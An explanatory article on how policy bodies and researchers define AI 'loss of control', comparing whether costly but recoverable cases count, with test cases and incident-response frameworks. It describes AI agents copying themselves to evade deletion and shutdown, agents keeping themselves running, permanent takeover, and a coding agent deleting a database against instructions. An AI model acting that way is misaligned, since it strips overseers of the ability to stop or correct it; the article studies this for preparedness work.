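# Does AI loss of control include cases where control can still be regained at high cost?

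## What control is, and which cases are in dispute

In artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control broadly means that people can no longer direct, change or stop an AI system. Lawmakers and companies have quickly adopted the phrase. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, identify it in a Californian statute on reporting AI incidents, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, a bill in the United States Senate and the published policies of several AI companies. They found no agreed meaning across these documents.

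In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how analysts might detect loss-of-control events from public information, an AI policy practitioner calls the term "poorly defined to date" and says it covers a "very wide spectrum" of events. These range from a chatbot slipping past one of its guardrails to human extinction. Older writing on AI safety had little need to classify the cases in between, because it assumed that people either keep a sufficiently capable machine under control or face existential danger. Newer work treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so it has to decide what to call an event in which people regain control, but only with great difficulty or at ruinous expense.

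### Control over the system

The European code of practice describes control as the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Directing a model means giving it a task or a limit and having it comply. Modifying it means changing its training, instructions or permissions. Shutting it down means ending its operation, which for software means ending every running copy. A person can lose one of these abilities and keep another. For example, a programmer whose coding agent ignores instructions has failed to direct it but can still close the program.

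*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The scale starts with explicit control, under which the system follows orders to the letter. This is unsafe because literal obedience can do damage, and it is impossible for an order such as "Disobey me." Under implicit control, the system applies common sense to a command, and under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the person wants. The last level is delegated control, under which the system doesn't wait for a command but acts on what it predicts people would approve of. Each step gives the system more latitude, which protects people from badly worded orders but makes the system harder to predict. Yampolskiy considers full delegation to be loss of control already. Uuk and colleagues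 place the loss earlier, at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system that is supposed to interpret their commands sensibly.

Control also differs from alignment, which means pursuing the goals that people intend. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but people can also control a misaligned one if their safeguards are strong enough. Regaining control therefore does not require correcting the system's goals.

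*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on AI risk named after Nancy Leveson's book on safety engineering, breaks control into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A company that runs an AI agent senses what the agent does mainly through logs. If the agent copies itself to other machines, the copies run outside those logs and any countermeasure has to reach all of them, so the company's sensing and its ability to act fail together. The essay describes loss of control as a process, often a breach followed by escalations, in which a situation drifts towards a state from which nobody can recover. On this view, recovery may remain possible for a long time while growing harder, and the dispute over definitions is about whether that period already counts as loss of control.

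### Control as setting and achieving goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that even long discussions of the subject rarely establish what control is. They also think most of the literature is wrong to focus on whether people can constrain the AI, because people ultimately care about whether they can still get what they need, such as a reliable food supply.

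Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal doesn't count if it will happen whatever anyone does, so nobody is in control of the sunrise. Someone who plays a lottery fairly isn't in control of winning it either, because they could win but can't do so reliably. Whoever sets the goals, whether a person, a company or a government, is an "entity", and the means it uses to reach them is its "system". The relation is written as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which returns "yes" when the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of a goal if the function returns "yes" for at least one system available to it. It can be in control of one goal but not another, even when the first is a step towards the second.

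Control comes in levels. If a delivery driver loses control of a truck, the company can send a replacement and still deliver the goods. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company also loses control of timely delivery. Whether something is under control also depends on whose control is meant. When a driver steals the load, his employer loses control of the delivery, but the driver is in full control of his own plans.

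This account matches ordinary speech better than its rivals do in one respect, because it allows lost control to be regained. A driver who skids on a wet road and straightens out did lose control, and then regained it. But the account is also very broad. Chin and colleagues leave "plausible" and "reliable" to be judged in context, and they accept that loss of control in their sense has long existed and does not require a superintelligent machine. A government cannot use so broad a definition to decide which events to prepare for. The definition does, however, require anyone who uses the term to say who has lost control, and of what.

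The common definitions differ on whose control is lost. Uuk and colleagues take the developer's point of view. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, takes the operator's. It defines loss of control as a model departing from its authorised constraints to the point where a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes systems operating outside "anyone's control". If an agent escaped the control of the company that runs it but a government could still shut it down, IST's definition would count that as loss of control, but the report's arguably would not.

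### Control, harm and repair

Discussions of recovery often fail to distinguish between regaining control of the system, ending the harm, and repairing the damage, which do not always occur together. If engineers switch off a system that has already helped release a pathogen, the epidemic will continue. A company may stop a faulty agent at once but never recover the files it deleted. A broken thermostat, an example from Chin and colleagues, is a loss of control that need not hurt anyone.

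Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds the separation into an emergency plan. Containment comes first. It stops the system from operating freely, for instance by cutting its access to networks, data centres or power, though the system may still exist. Threat neutralization then removes the danger. It has to come before anyone relaxes the containment, because an adversarial system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices and could restart itself. Gruetzemacher uses "recovery" to mean the later rebuilding of damaged infrastructure and institutions, which a society might finish years after it recovers control.

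Stix and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they sort events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to prevent the system from taking further unintended and harmful actions, and how difficult it is to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. It does not include the difficulty of repairing the damage. They compare the process to a row of falling dominoes, where interrupting the harm means halting the cascade partway, not standing the fallen pieces up again. A brief event can therefore be severe, and an event whose damage lasts for decades can have low persistence if people ended it quickly.

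Loss of control can also be *active* or *passive*. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back, even if no AI system resists. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the passive form as delegation to systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or which leave people with no incentive to oversee them.

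Researchers have focused mostly on active loss of control that nobody intended, but recovering from passive loss of control can also be costly. One of Gruetzemacher's recoverable scenarios is a society that has depended on AI for so long that it has lost survival skills or control over its infrastructure. Such a society might start making its own decisions again after years of relearning how.

### Four test cases

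Four invented cases show where the definitions come under strain.

In case A, a coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions, and an engineer switches it off within minutes. In case B, an agent copies itself across networks in many countries faster than technicians can delete the copies. Governments and network operators eventually remove it, but only by shutting down networks for weeks, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. In case C, a small program spreads in the same way and does no harm, but nobody can ever remove every copy. In case D, AI systems permanently take over the institutions and infrastructure that people depend on.

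| Case | Severity | Persistence | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deleted database | Low | Low: minutes | Possible if backups exist |
| B: self-copying agent | High | High, but finite: weeks of shutdowns | Possible, at great expense |
| C: harmless program | None | The program is permanent, but there is no harm to stop | Not needed |
| D: takeover | Extreme | Permanent | Impossible |

Case D counts as loss of control on any of the definitions above. Case A is almost as easy to classify. Stix and colleagues cite a real example of this kind, in which a coding system wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They conclude that the event falls outside the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", because regaining control was simple. They think the European code's wording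 would include it, since the user could not reliably direct the system and the code sets no condition about recovery. The two wordings lead to different classifications of case A, but each does so fairly clearly. Any definition with a demanding recovery condition (the part that states how hard regaining control must be) excludes the case.

Case C is harder because full control never returns, which meets even the strictest recovery condition, yet nobody suffers. Such a case is plausible. Chin and colleagues mention AI systems that people might find practically impossible to turn off because they run somewhere remote or on a blockchain, a ledger maintained jointly by many computers. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, points to existing agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running,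 and reports credible fears among scientists of "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Such a species could persist without doing harm. Gruetzemacher grants that control can be impossible to regain without extinction or catastrophe following, though the outcomes he has in mind, such as dystopia or the marginalisation of humanity, are still bad. He also confines the term to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk, which would rule out case C on severity alone.

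Case B tests whether an event must be irrecoverable to count as loss of control, whereas case C tests whether being irrecoverable is enough. In case B, the agent's operator has plainly lost control of it, but it is less clear whether everyone has. The goal-based account of Chin and colleagues helps explain why. If the goal is only that the agent is gone, governments have a drastic means of achieving it, so they arguably never lost control. If the goal is that the agent is gone and the networks are still running, they have no means of achieving it during those weeks. People who disagree about case B may therefore agree on every fact but have different goals in mind.

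In case B, the effort to regain control also causes harm. Chin and colleagues warn that an attempt to regain full control can do more damage than the original failure. Their example is a government that finds its AI border-monitoring system unreliable, replaces it with a battle-ready force during repairs, and so provokes a war with a distrustful neighbour. A network shutdown lasting weeks would be a milder example. If the response would do enough damage, officials may reasonably decline to use it, and control can then be regained in theory but not in practice.

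In November 2025, Stix and colleagues pointed out that the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" leaves open whether an event counts when regaining control is extremely difficult and costly but still possible. They lean towards including such events, reading the phrase to cover any event in which regaining control is impossible or very difficult and costly. But the phrase can also be read more narrowly. In case B, everyone knows that networks can be shut down, which could count as a clear path, but nobody can be sure beforehand that a shutdown will catch every copy, or that governments will bear the expense for long enough to find out. Singapore AISI's new definition, published in July 2026, uses the same phrase and so also leaves case B undecided.

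## How definitions treat cases in which control can be regained

The phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which leaves case B undecided, comes from a series of scientific reviews that governments launched at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Bengio has chaired all three editions so far. Each words loss of control differently, and only the latest wording comes close to a direct answer on whether the term covers cases where recovery is possible but costly.

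### Three editions of the International AI Safety Report

The May 2024 interim edition of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer "meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even if it becomes clear that the agents are causing harm. This definition does not require the loss to be permanent. It concerns what society can do at a given moment, so it could include cases in which society later regains control.

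The interim edition mentions irreversibility separately, in a passage on consequences, where Bengio writes that an "irreversible loss of control" over some systems would not necessarily be catastrophic. He compares such systems to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. If every loss of control were irreversible, the word "irreversible" would be redundant, so the interim edition seems to allow for reversible losses. This is weak evidence, though, because writers often use redundant adjectives.

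Under this wording, whether case B counts as loss of control depends on the word "meaningfully". Governments eventually constrain the self-copying agent by shutting down networks for weeks, but someone could deny that this constrains it meaningfully. Case C, the harmless program that nobody can fully remove, probably counts because it closely resembles the viruses in Bengio's comparison.

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, added a condition about recovery to the definition. Loss of control now required that AI systems operate outside of anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The passage on consequences kept the comparison with viruses but dropped the word "irreversible".

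The 2025 definition requires both that nobody controls the AI and that there is no clear path to regaining control. If an agent ignores its operators for an hour while they look for someone with a key to the server room, nobody controls it during that hour, but the path to regaining control is clear. In ordinary English the operators have lost control, but under the 2025 definition no loss-of-control scenario has occurred. The recovery condition therefore makes the technical meaning of "loss of control" narrower than the everyday one.

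Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the condition again in the second edition, published in February 2026. Their section on loss of control opens with a definition under which regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible", but the executive summary and glossary still use "no clear path to regaining control". They don't explain the difference. They describe other changes since 2025, such as a narrower focus on risks at the frontier of AI, and their update on loss of control covers new findings about AI capabilities, but they don't mention the definition in either place. The February edition is still the latest in the series, so both wordings are current.

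The newer wording covers some cases in which people can regain control, because it includes cases where doing so would be "extremely costly" as well as cases where it would be impossible. This implies that people can lose control of a system even if they still have an extremely costly way to stop it. If control meant the ability to stop a system at any cost, a system that governments could stop only by wrecking their economies would still be under their control, and the words "extremely costly" would never apply to anything.

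The glossary describes control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it, and sets no limit on the cost of doing so. The 2025 edition's slightly different definition also required the ability to exercise oversight. People who could switch off a system but not monitor it would therefore lack control under the 2025 definition but arguably have it under the newer one.

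Bengio and colleagues also write that they focus on "particularly severe scenarios" in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The more natural interpretation is that this condition is part of their definition of loss of control, because the summary at the head of their section includes it in the definition without qualification. But the condition could instead describe only the severe scenarios they chose to discuss, in which case milder, easily recovered events would also count as loss of control.

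They also exclude passive loss of control, and discuss similar scenarios in a section on human autonomy. Case D, the permanent takeover of institutions and infrastructure, would fall outside their section on loss of control if people had handed everything over gradually and no AI system had ever resisted them. They treat the unintended behaviour of present-day systems as a reliability problem, and case A, the deleted database, belongs in that category.

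### What "no clear path" can mean

A path to regaining control is a course of action that would stop a system or bring it back under human direction. "No clear path" could mean that nobody knows of such a path, that any such path would require unacceptable sacrifices, or that none exists.

Some notation helps to compare these readings. Let *P* be the set of all courses of action that would restore control, and let *K* be the subset of *P* that the people responding to the event know about. The recovery cost, *R*, is the lowest total cost of any course of action in *P*, including any damage the response does. If *P* is empty, *R* is infinite. Let *L* be the highest cost that the responders can bear, and *E* the point at which a cost becomes extreme.

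| Wording | Condition |
|---|---|
| "No clear path", meaning that no path is known | *K* is empty |
| "No clear path", meaning that no path is affordable | *R* > *L* |
| "No clear path", meaning that no path exists | *P* is empty |
| "Extremely costly or impossible" | *R* ≥ *E* |

An event in which *P* is empty meets all four conditions, because if no path exists, nobody can know of one or take one at an acceptable cost. When paths do exist, knowledge and cost can vary independently. For example, governments might know that they could stop an agent by cutting the power to every data centre where it could be running, and also know that doing so would shut down hospitals and payment systems.

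The opposite combination, a way to stop the spread that cost almost nothing but that no defender knew about, occurred in the WannaCry outbreak of May 2017. WannaCry was a malicious program, not an AI system, but it spread by itself from machine to machine and encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found an unregistered web address in its code and bought it for about ten dollars to track the infections. The program turned out to stop spreading whenever that address responded, so his purchase largely halted the outbreak, although he hadn't known that it would.

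If "no clear path" means that no path is known, then neither the 2025 wording nor the 2026 wording contains the other:

| | Recovery is cheap | Recovery is ruinous or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| People know a path | Neither wording applies | Only the 2026 wording applies (if recovery is possible) |
| People know no path | Only the 2025 wording applies | Both wordings apply |

How the newer wording compares with the older one depends on what "no clear path" means. If it means that no path exists, the newer wording simply widens the older one by including costly recoveries. If it means that no path is known, the newer wording adds cases with a known but ruinous path and excludes events like WannaCry, in which people are helpless until they stumble on an easy remedy. If it means that no path has an acceptable cost, the two wordings cover the same events, provided that the same costs count as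 unacceptable and as "extremely costly".

The choice also affects when people can apply the definition. During an emergency, officials can ask the responders whether anyone knows a path to regaining control. They can't learn the recovery cost this way, because it depends on the least costly path, which may not have been discovered yet. The day before Hutchins bought the address, an honest estimate of the cost of stopping WannaCry would have been far too high. The drawback of classifying events by whether anyone knows a path is that the classification changes as people learn, so an event that qualifies in the morning, because nobody knows what to do, may no longer qualify in the afternoon.

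Of the three readings, the wording gives the least support to the one on which no path exists, since leaving out "clear" would have expressed that. A clear path is usually one that people can see, which suggests that no path is known. But "clear" can also mean free of obstacles, and a path that leads through the collapse of the banking system isn't clear in that sense. The 2026 edition gives some support to the reading about cost, because its glossary and its section on loss of control agree only on that reading. Stix and colleagues had interpreted the phrase in roughly the same way a few months earlier. However, the need to make the 2026 edition consistent doesn't show what the phrase was intended to mean in the 2025 edition.

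The four test cases come out as follows:

| Case | No path is known | No path is affordable | No path exists | "Extremely costly or impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deleted database | No | No | No | No |
| B: self-copying agent | Only if a known path must also be sure to work | Depends on the limit | No | Yes, if the cost counts as extreme |
| C: harmless program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
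| D: takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The columns differ only on case B. If a path counts as known only when people are confident that it will work, no path is known at first, and case B qualifies as loss of control until the copies start to disappear.

Whether recovery is affordable depends on who pays. The agent's developer probably could not afford tens of billions of dollars, but governments can, and in case B they do. "Extremely costly" therefore needs a point of comparison. Tens of billions of dollars would bankrupt most companies but are less than 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. The 2026 wording probably includes case B, since going weeks without networks is an extreme sacrifice to make to switch off a program, but Bengio and colleagues give no figure that would settle it.

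Case C, the harmless program, counts as loss of control in every column because none of the four conditions requires harm. Bengio and colleagues' limit to "particularly severe scenarios" would exclude it if that limit is part of their definition, but not if it only describes what they chose to discuss.

### Definitions without a recovery condition

Several organisations define loss of control without mentioning whether control can be regained. The European code of practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, refers to risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists self-replication, deception and resistance to goal changes among the possible causes.

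The word "or" makes this definition ambiguous. Losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model could mean losing any one of these abilities or losing all three. Stix and colleagues assume that losing one is enough, which is why they think the code covers incidents like case A. If a company has to lose all three, case A doesn't count. Case B counts on either reading, because for weeks nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut down the copies.

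"A model" presumably includes its copies as well as the original. The developer of the self-copying agent may still hold the original, and can retrain it or shut it down while the copies run elsewhere. If only the original counted, the developer would not have lost control of anything, and self-replication could hardly cause loss of control, yet the code describes it as a cause.

A newer official definition is very similar. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs, released a brief on an incident involving OpenAI's agents. The panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the term for cases in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. "Constrain" replaces the European code's "modify".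 The change matters when responders can isolate a system but not alter it, for instance by cutting off the networks it uses. The panel also writes that it does not predict "severe" loss of control, which suggests that it thinks losses of control vary in severity and that an event need not be severe to count as one.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), of the research institute RAND, describe loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Their focus on emergency planning gives them a reason to include recoverable events, since there would be little point in planning a response to an event that no response could affect. Unlike the European code's definition, theirs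 includes a condition about harm, which probably excludes case C.

IST's definition concerns only the operator's control, so it includes case B from the moment the operator loses control of the agent. IST sorts events into five levels, so it can include an event without treating it as a catastrophe.

These definitions all describe a state that can end. People who cannot stop a system have lost control of it, even if they stop it a month later. The word "reliably", in the wordings of the European code and the UN panel, partly takes the place of a separate condition about recovery. If governments can stop an agent only by shutting down networks for weeks, and aren't sure beforehand that this will succeed, they cannot stop it reliably. A definition of this kind therefore includes case B without any judgement about what recovery would cost.

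The drawback of leaving recovery out of the definition is that the words "direct, constrain or stop" then cover both a worldwide emergency and an agent that disobeys one instruction on one computer. Anyone who wants to exclude the small cases needs another way to do so, such as a threshold of harm.

Stix and colleagues instead give each degree its own name. A *deviation* is an unintended event that does limited harm and is easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* is a severe event that is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but still possible to contain. *Strict loss of control* is a maximally severe and permanent event, such as human extinction. Case A is a deviation, case B is bounded and case D is strict. Case C fits none of these descriptions well, because it is permanent but not severe.

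The definitions take three broad approaches. A wide definition counts costly but recoverable cases as loss of control, a narrow one counts only unrecoverable cases, and a graded one includes both as separately named degrees. The following table covers all the definitions discussed so far. All of them include case D, at least if the AI systems actively undermine human control.

| Definition | Recovery condition | Case A: deleted database | Case B: self-copying agent |
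|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2024 | None | No | Depends on "meaningfully constrain" |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No clear path | No | Undecided |
| European code of practice, 2025 | None | Yes, if losing one ability is enough | Yes |
| Somani and colleagues, 2025 | None | Probably not, as catastrophe is unlikely | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues, 2025 | Varies with the degree | Only as a deviation | Yes, as bounded loss of control |
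| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Extremely costly or impossible; elsewhere, no clear path | No | Yes, if the cost counts as extreme |
| IST, 2026 | None | Arguably | Yes |
| Singapore AISI, 2026 | No clear path | No | Undecided |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026 | None | Yes, if losing one ability is enough | Yes |

None of these definitions clearly excludes case B. The strongest support for a narrow definition is the phrase "no clear path", which supports one only if it means that no path exists.

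### Aviation, industrial control and existential risk

Other fields used the phrase "loss of control" long before AI researchers defined it, and aviation has the most experience with it. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific before its crew levelled out and landed in San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured and the aircraft was extensively damaged. American investigators concluded that the captain had lost control of the aeroplane, even though he regained it.

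The International Civil Aviation Organization and an American safety group maintain the standard classification of aviation accidents and incidents, which follows the same usage. Its category for loss of control in flight covers deviations from the intended flight path, including stalls, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots routinely practise recovering from stalls and from upsets, in which an aircraft tilts, climbs or dives far outside its normal range. But the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, reserves the term in its accident statistics for accidents in which the deviation was unrecoverable.

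The broader usage in aviation gives limited support to a wide definition for AI. An aircraft that is out of control recovers or crashes within minutes. Aviation therefore has hardly any cases in which control could be regained, but only with weeks of work and a great deal of money, and its safety officials have never had to decide how to classify them. A crew also controls a single aircraft, whereas nobody is in a comparable position with an agent that has copied itself across many countries.

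Safety engineers have met the same difficulty in applying their methods to AI. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adapts a method for finding hazards in engineered systems that treats accidents as failures of control. It analyzes a simple arrangement of controller and controlled system, and leaves for later work cases with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves, or no single controller. Case B has at least two of these features.

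A distinction from industrial control looks more useful. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking methods. Its version for industrial systems such as factories and power grids has separate entries for "denial of control" and "loss of control". In denial of control, an attacker temporarily prevents operators from adjusting a process. In loss of control, the interruption is sustained or the process runs away, and operators cannot issue commands even after the attacker's interference has subsided. As an example of loss of control, MITRE describes an attack on a German steel mill in which a blast furnace shut down in an uncontrolled way, causing massive damage.

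In MITRE's usage, a "loss" need not be permanent. Its parallel entry for "loss of view", in which operators can no longer see what a plant is doing, includes cases that engineers can fix by restarting the equipment on site. By analogy, case B would be a loss of control and case A at most a denial. Like MITRE, AI policy could give short and sustained interruptions different names.

The test that separates the two entries is harder to apply to AI. MITRE's distinction depends on what happens once the interference stops, which makes sense when an outside attacker interferes with a machine that has no part in the attack. A self-copying agent, however, is both the source of the interference and the system that people want to control. Once it stops evading them, they have control again, so there is no separate moment at which to apply the test. MITRE's entries also don't mention cost, so a plant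 that takes a month to restart has suffered a sustained loss however much the restart costs.

By contrast, two definitions from writing on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's whole future, exclude disasters from which humanity fully recovers, however many people they kill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined such a risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under Ord's definition, the collapse of civilisation counts only if humanity cannot rebuild.

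Permanence is essential to the concept of existential catastrophe because Bostrom and Ord use it to identify events that would deprive humanity of nearly all the value its future might hold. A temporary disaster, however terrible, leaves most of that future intact. Ord still includes cases in which a remote chance of recovery remains, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. A narrow definition of loss of control that allowed no chance of recovery would therefore be stricter than his definition of existential catastrophe.

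People who study loss of control mainly as a route to existential catastrophe have good reason to care most about the permanent cases, but that doesn't mean the term should cover only those. An existential catastrophe is an outcome for humanity, while loss of control is a relation between people and a machine, and either can occur without the other. A nuclear war could destroy humanity's future without involving any AI system, and in case C people permanently lose control of a program but their future is unaffected.

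A definition that requires permanence is also hard to apply during an incident. Officials facing a self-copying agent on its third day cannot know how the incident will end, so they would learn only afterwards whether they had been dealing with loss of control. Philosophers avoid this problem when they define a catastrophe by its permanence, because they are comparing possible futures and can stipulate how each one ends.

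## What regaining control requires, and when it becomes too costly or impossible

Officials facing the self-copying agent of case B can find out which steps remain, who can take them and how fast the copies are spreading, though they cannot foresee how the incident will end. Those facts determine whether people regain control at low cost, at ruinous cost or never. Many of these facts concern the responders rather than the agent.

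### The steps of recovery

Gruetzemacher divides incident management into detection, verification, response and recovery, with response split into containment and threat neutralization. The sequence closely follows a 2012 guide to computer security incidents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. "Restoration" is a clearer name for recovery, which here means rebuilding whatever the incident broke.

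According to Somani and colleagues, detection currently relies on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by the company that built it, with little checking by outsiders. A model may behave differently in use than it did in tests, and people can run and alter an open-source model where nobody monitors it. Late detection makes every later step harder, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

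Once someone has raised the alarm, responders have to verify what is happening and what is causing it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times with different players in the roles of senior American national security officials. In the first turn, the players faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they could not sensibly choose one until they knew the culprit. That delay matters because a program that doubles its copies every day would have 128 times as many after a week.

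Containment works by denying an AI system the infrastructure it needs. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds, roughly ordered by how much people would harm themselves by shutting them down: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power supplies. The system would need all five to operate worldwide, though fewer might sustain it in one region. Responders may not know which machines it is using and would then have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, which would cause most of the damage from containment.

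Removal of the threat is harder to confirm than containment, because responders have to establish that nothing remains that could restart the incident. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing machines back in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. The surest method he identifies is to leave the containment in place indefinitely or replace the affected networks and computers entirely. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. Replacement still matters to the definition, because as long as people are physically able to replace the hardware, they can regain control of a system that runs on it, however high the cost.

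The cost of regaining control includes restarting the networks that responders shut down, but not rebuilding what the AI system destroyed, which counts toward the severity of the event. Gruetzemacher would judge restoration by more than its speed, and would call it inadequate if it concentrated power or closed off future choices. For example, restoration would be inadequate if an emergency government regained control from an AI system and then kept its emergency powers.

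### A framework for catastrophic incidents

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification aside and builds a framework around the remaining steps. He adopts the 2026 wording, under which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", and first divides scenarios into those two categories. Extremely costly scenarios call for a response plan, but no response would work in impossible ones, so the only useful effort is to prevent them.

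He then divides the extremely costly scenarios into adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, which have structural causes. For example, many AI agents might interact faster than people can oversee them, or compete for resources until they drain an energy grid or a financial market. He also includes societies too dependent on AI to agree to switch it off. He borrows his definition from Bengio and colleagues but covers more cases than they do, because they exclude passive loss of control.

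Accidental and adversarial scenarios need different forms of containment. Accidental dynamics stop once people break the connections that sustain them, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that people prepare in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when they leave their safe range. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. An adversary adapts to what responders do, so for adversarial scenarios Gruetzemacher recommends a ladder of deliberate steps, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. Each harsher measure would need approval from a higher authority, and would stay in force until the authorities had verified that the threat was gone.

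Both forms come in three classes, according to how much infrastructure the incident justifies disrupting.

| Class | Infrastructure affected | Adversarial: escalating measures | Accidental: circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points at which a person must approve |
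| 1 | Substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnection of infrastructure across borders |

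Case B, with its weeks of network shutdowns, would be a Class 1 adversarial incident. Gruetzemacher describes something very similar, a swarm of self-copying agents that are individually unsophisticated but hard to eradicate because they are everywhere. He distinguishes this from a capable system that has just escaped but hasn't spread, which responders can stop if they act quickly. His worst adversarial case is a system that is both capable and deeply embedded in infrastructure. At the mild end of the accidental scenarios, he uses "sub-LOC" (LOC being loss of control) for failures of oversight with a straightforward path back to full control. Stix and colleagues similarly use a separate term, "deviation", for easily recovered events.

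Gruetzemacher's classes do not fully match the definition he adopts. He writes that regaining control can be extremely costly in every class, yet Class 0 includes events that a developer can trivially stop without help. His example of a damaging Class 0 incident is an agent that releases malicious software before its developer detects and terminates it. The damage could be enormous even though the agent was easy to terminate. Under that definition, the event counts as loss of control only if the released software is itself very hard to stop. Otherwise, he has treated the severity of the damage as if it were the difficulty of regaining control.

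He also proposes that responders move to a higher class of measures once the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage those measures would do. This is reasonable if "damage" includes what the incident will do if nobody stops it. If it means only damage already done, the rule takes effect too late, because an agent can spread beyond anyone's ability to remove it before it has harmed anybody.

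### Recovery cost as a minimum

The recovery cost changes as an incident develops, so an exact definition has to include time. Let *x* be the state of an incident at a given moment, for instance the number of copies and where they are running. Let *P*(*x*, *T*) be the set of responses that are open to the responders and would restore control by a deadline *T*. Each response *u* costs *c*(*u*) to carry out and does *d*(*u*) of damage to everyone else. The recovery cost is then:

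*R*(*x*, *T*) = the minimum of *c*(*u*) + *d*(*u*) over all *u* in *P*(*x*, *T*)

*R* is again infinite if *P*(*x*, *T*) is empty. The deadline is needed because *R* doesn't count the damage the AI system does. Without a deadline, responders could choose a low-cost response that took a century while the system carried on as before.

Ecologists have used the same construction to study polluted lakes. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, considers a disturbance that destroys a property people value, such as clear water. The cost of a course of events is zero if the lake keeps the property throughout, and infinite if the lake has not regained it by the end of the period. Martin defines the lake's resilience as 1 divided by the lowest cost of any course available after the disturbance, so a lake that nobody can restore has a resilience of zero. If the disturbance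 could take several forms, she uses the worst.

Her method comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics used to determine whether someone with limited means of control can keep a changing system within acceptable bounds. The states from which this is possible form the "viability kernel". A lake can be clear today but outside the kernel, which means it will turn murky whatever its managers do. Similarly, people might be able to stop an AI system today but have no available policy that would preserve this ability.

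In Martin's model, phosphorus enters the lake from farms and leaves it at a steady rate. It also returns to the water from the sediment, and this return climbs steeply once the concentration passes a certain level. Whether the lake can recover depends on the rate of loss. At a high rate (2 in her units), the lake is reversible and clears when farmers cut their inputs. At 0.8, it is hysteretic, meaning that the water clears only after farmers cut inputs well below the level at which it turned murky. At 0.4, the change is irreversible, and no cut in inputs will clear the water.

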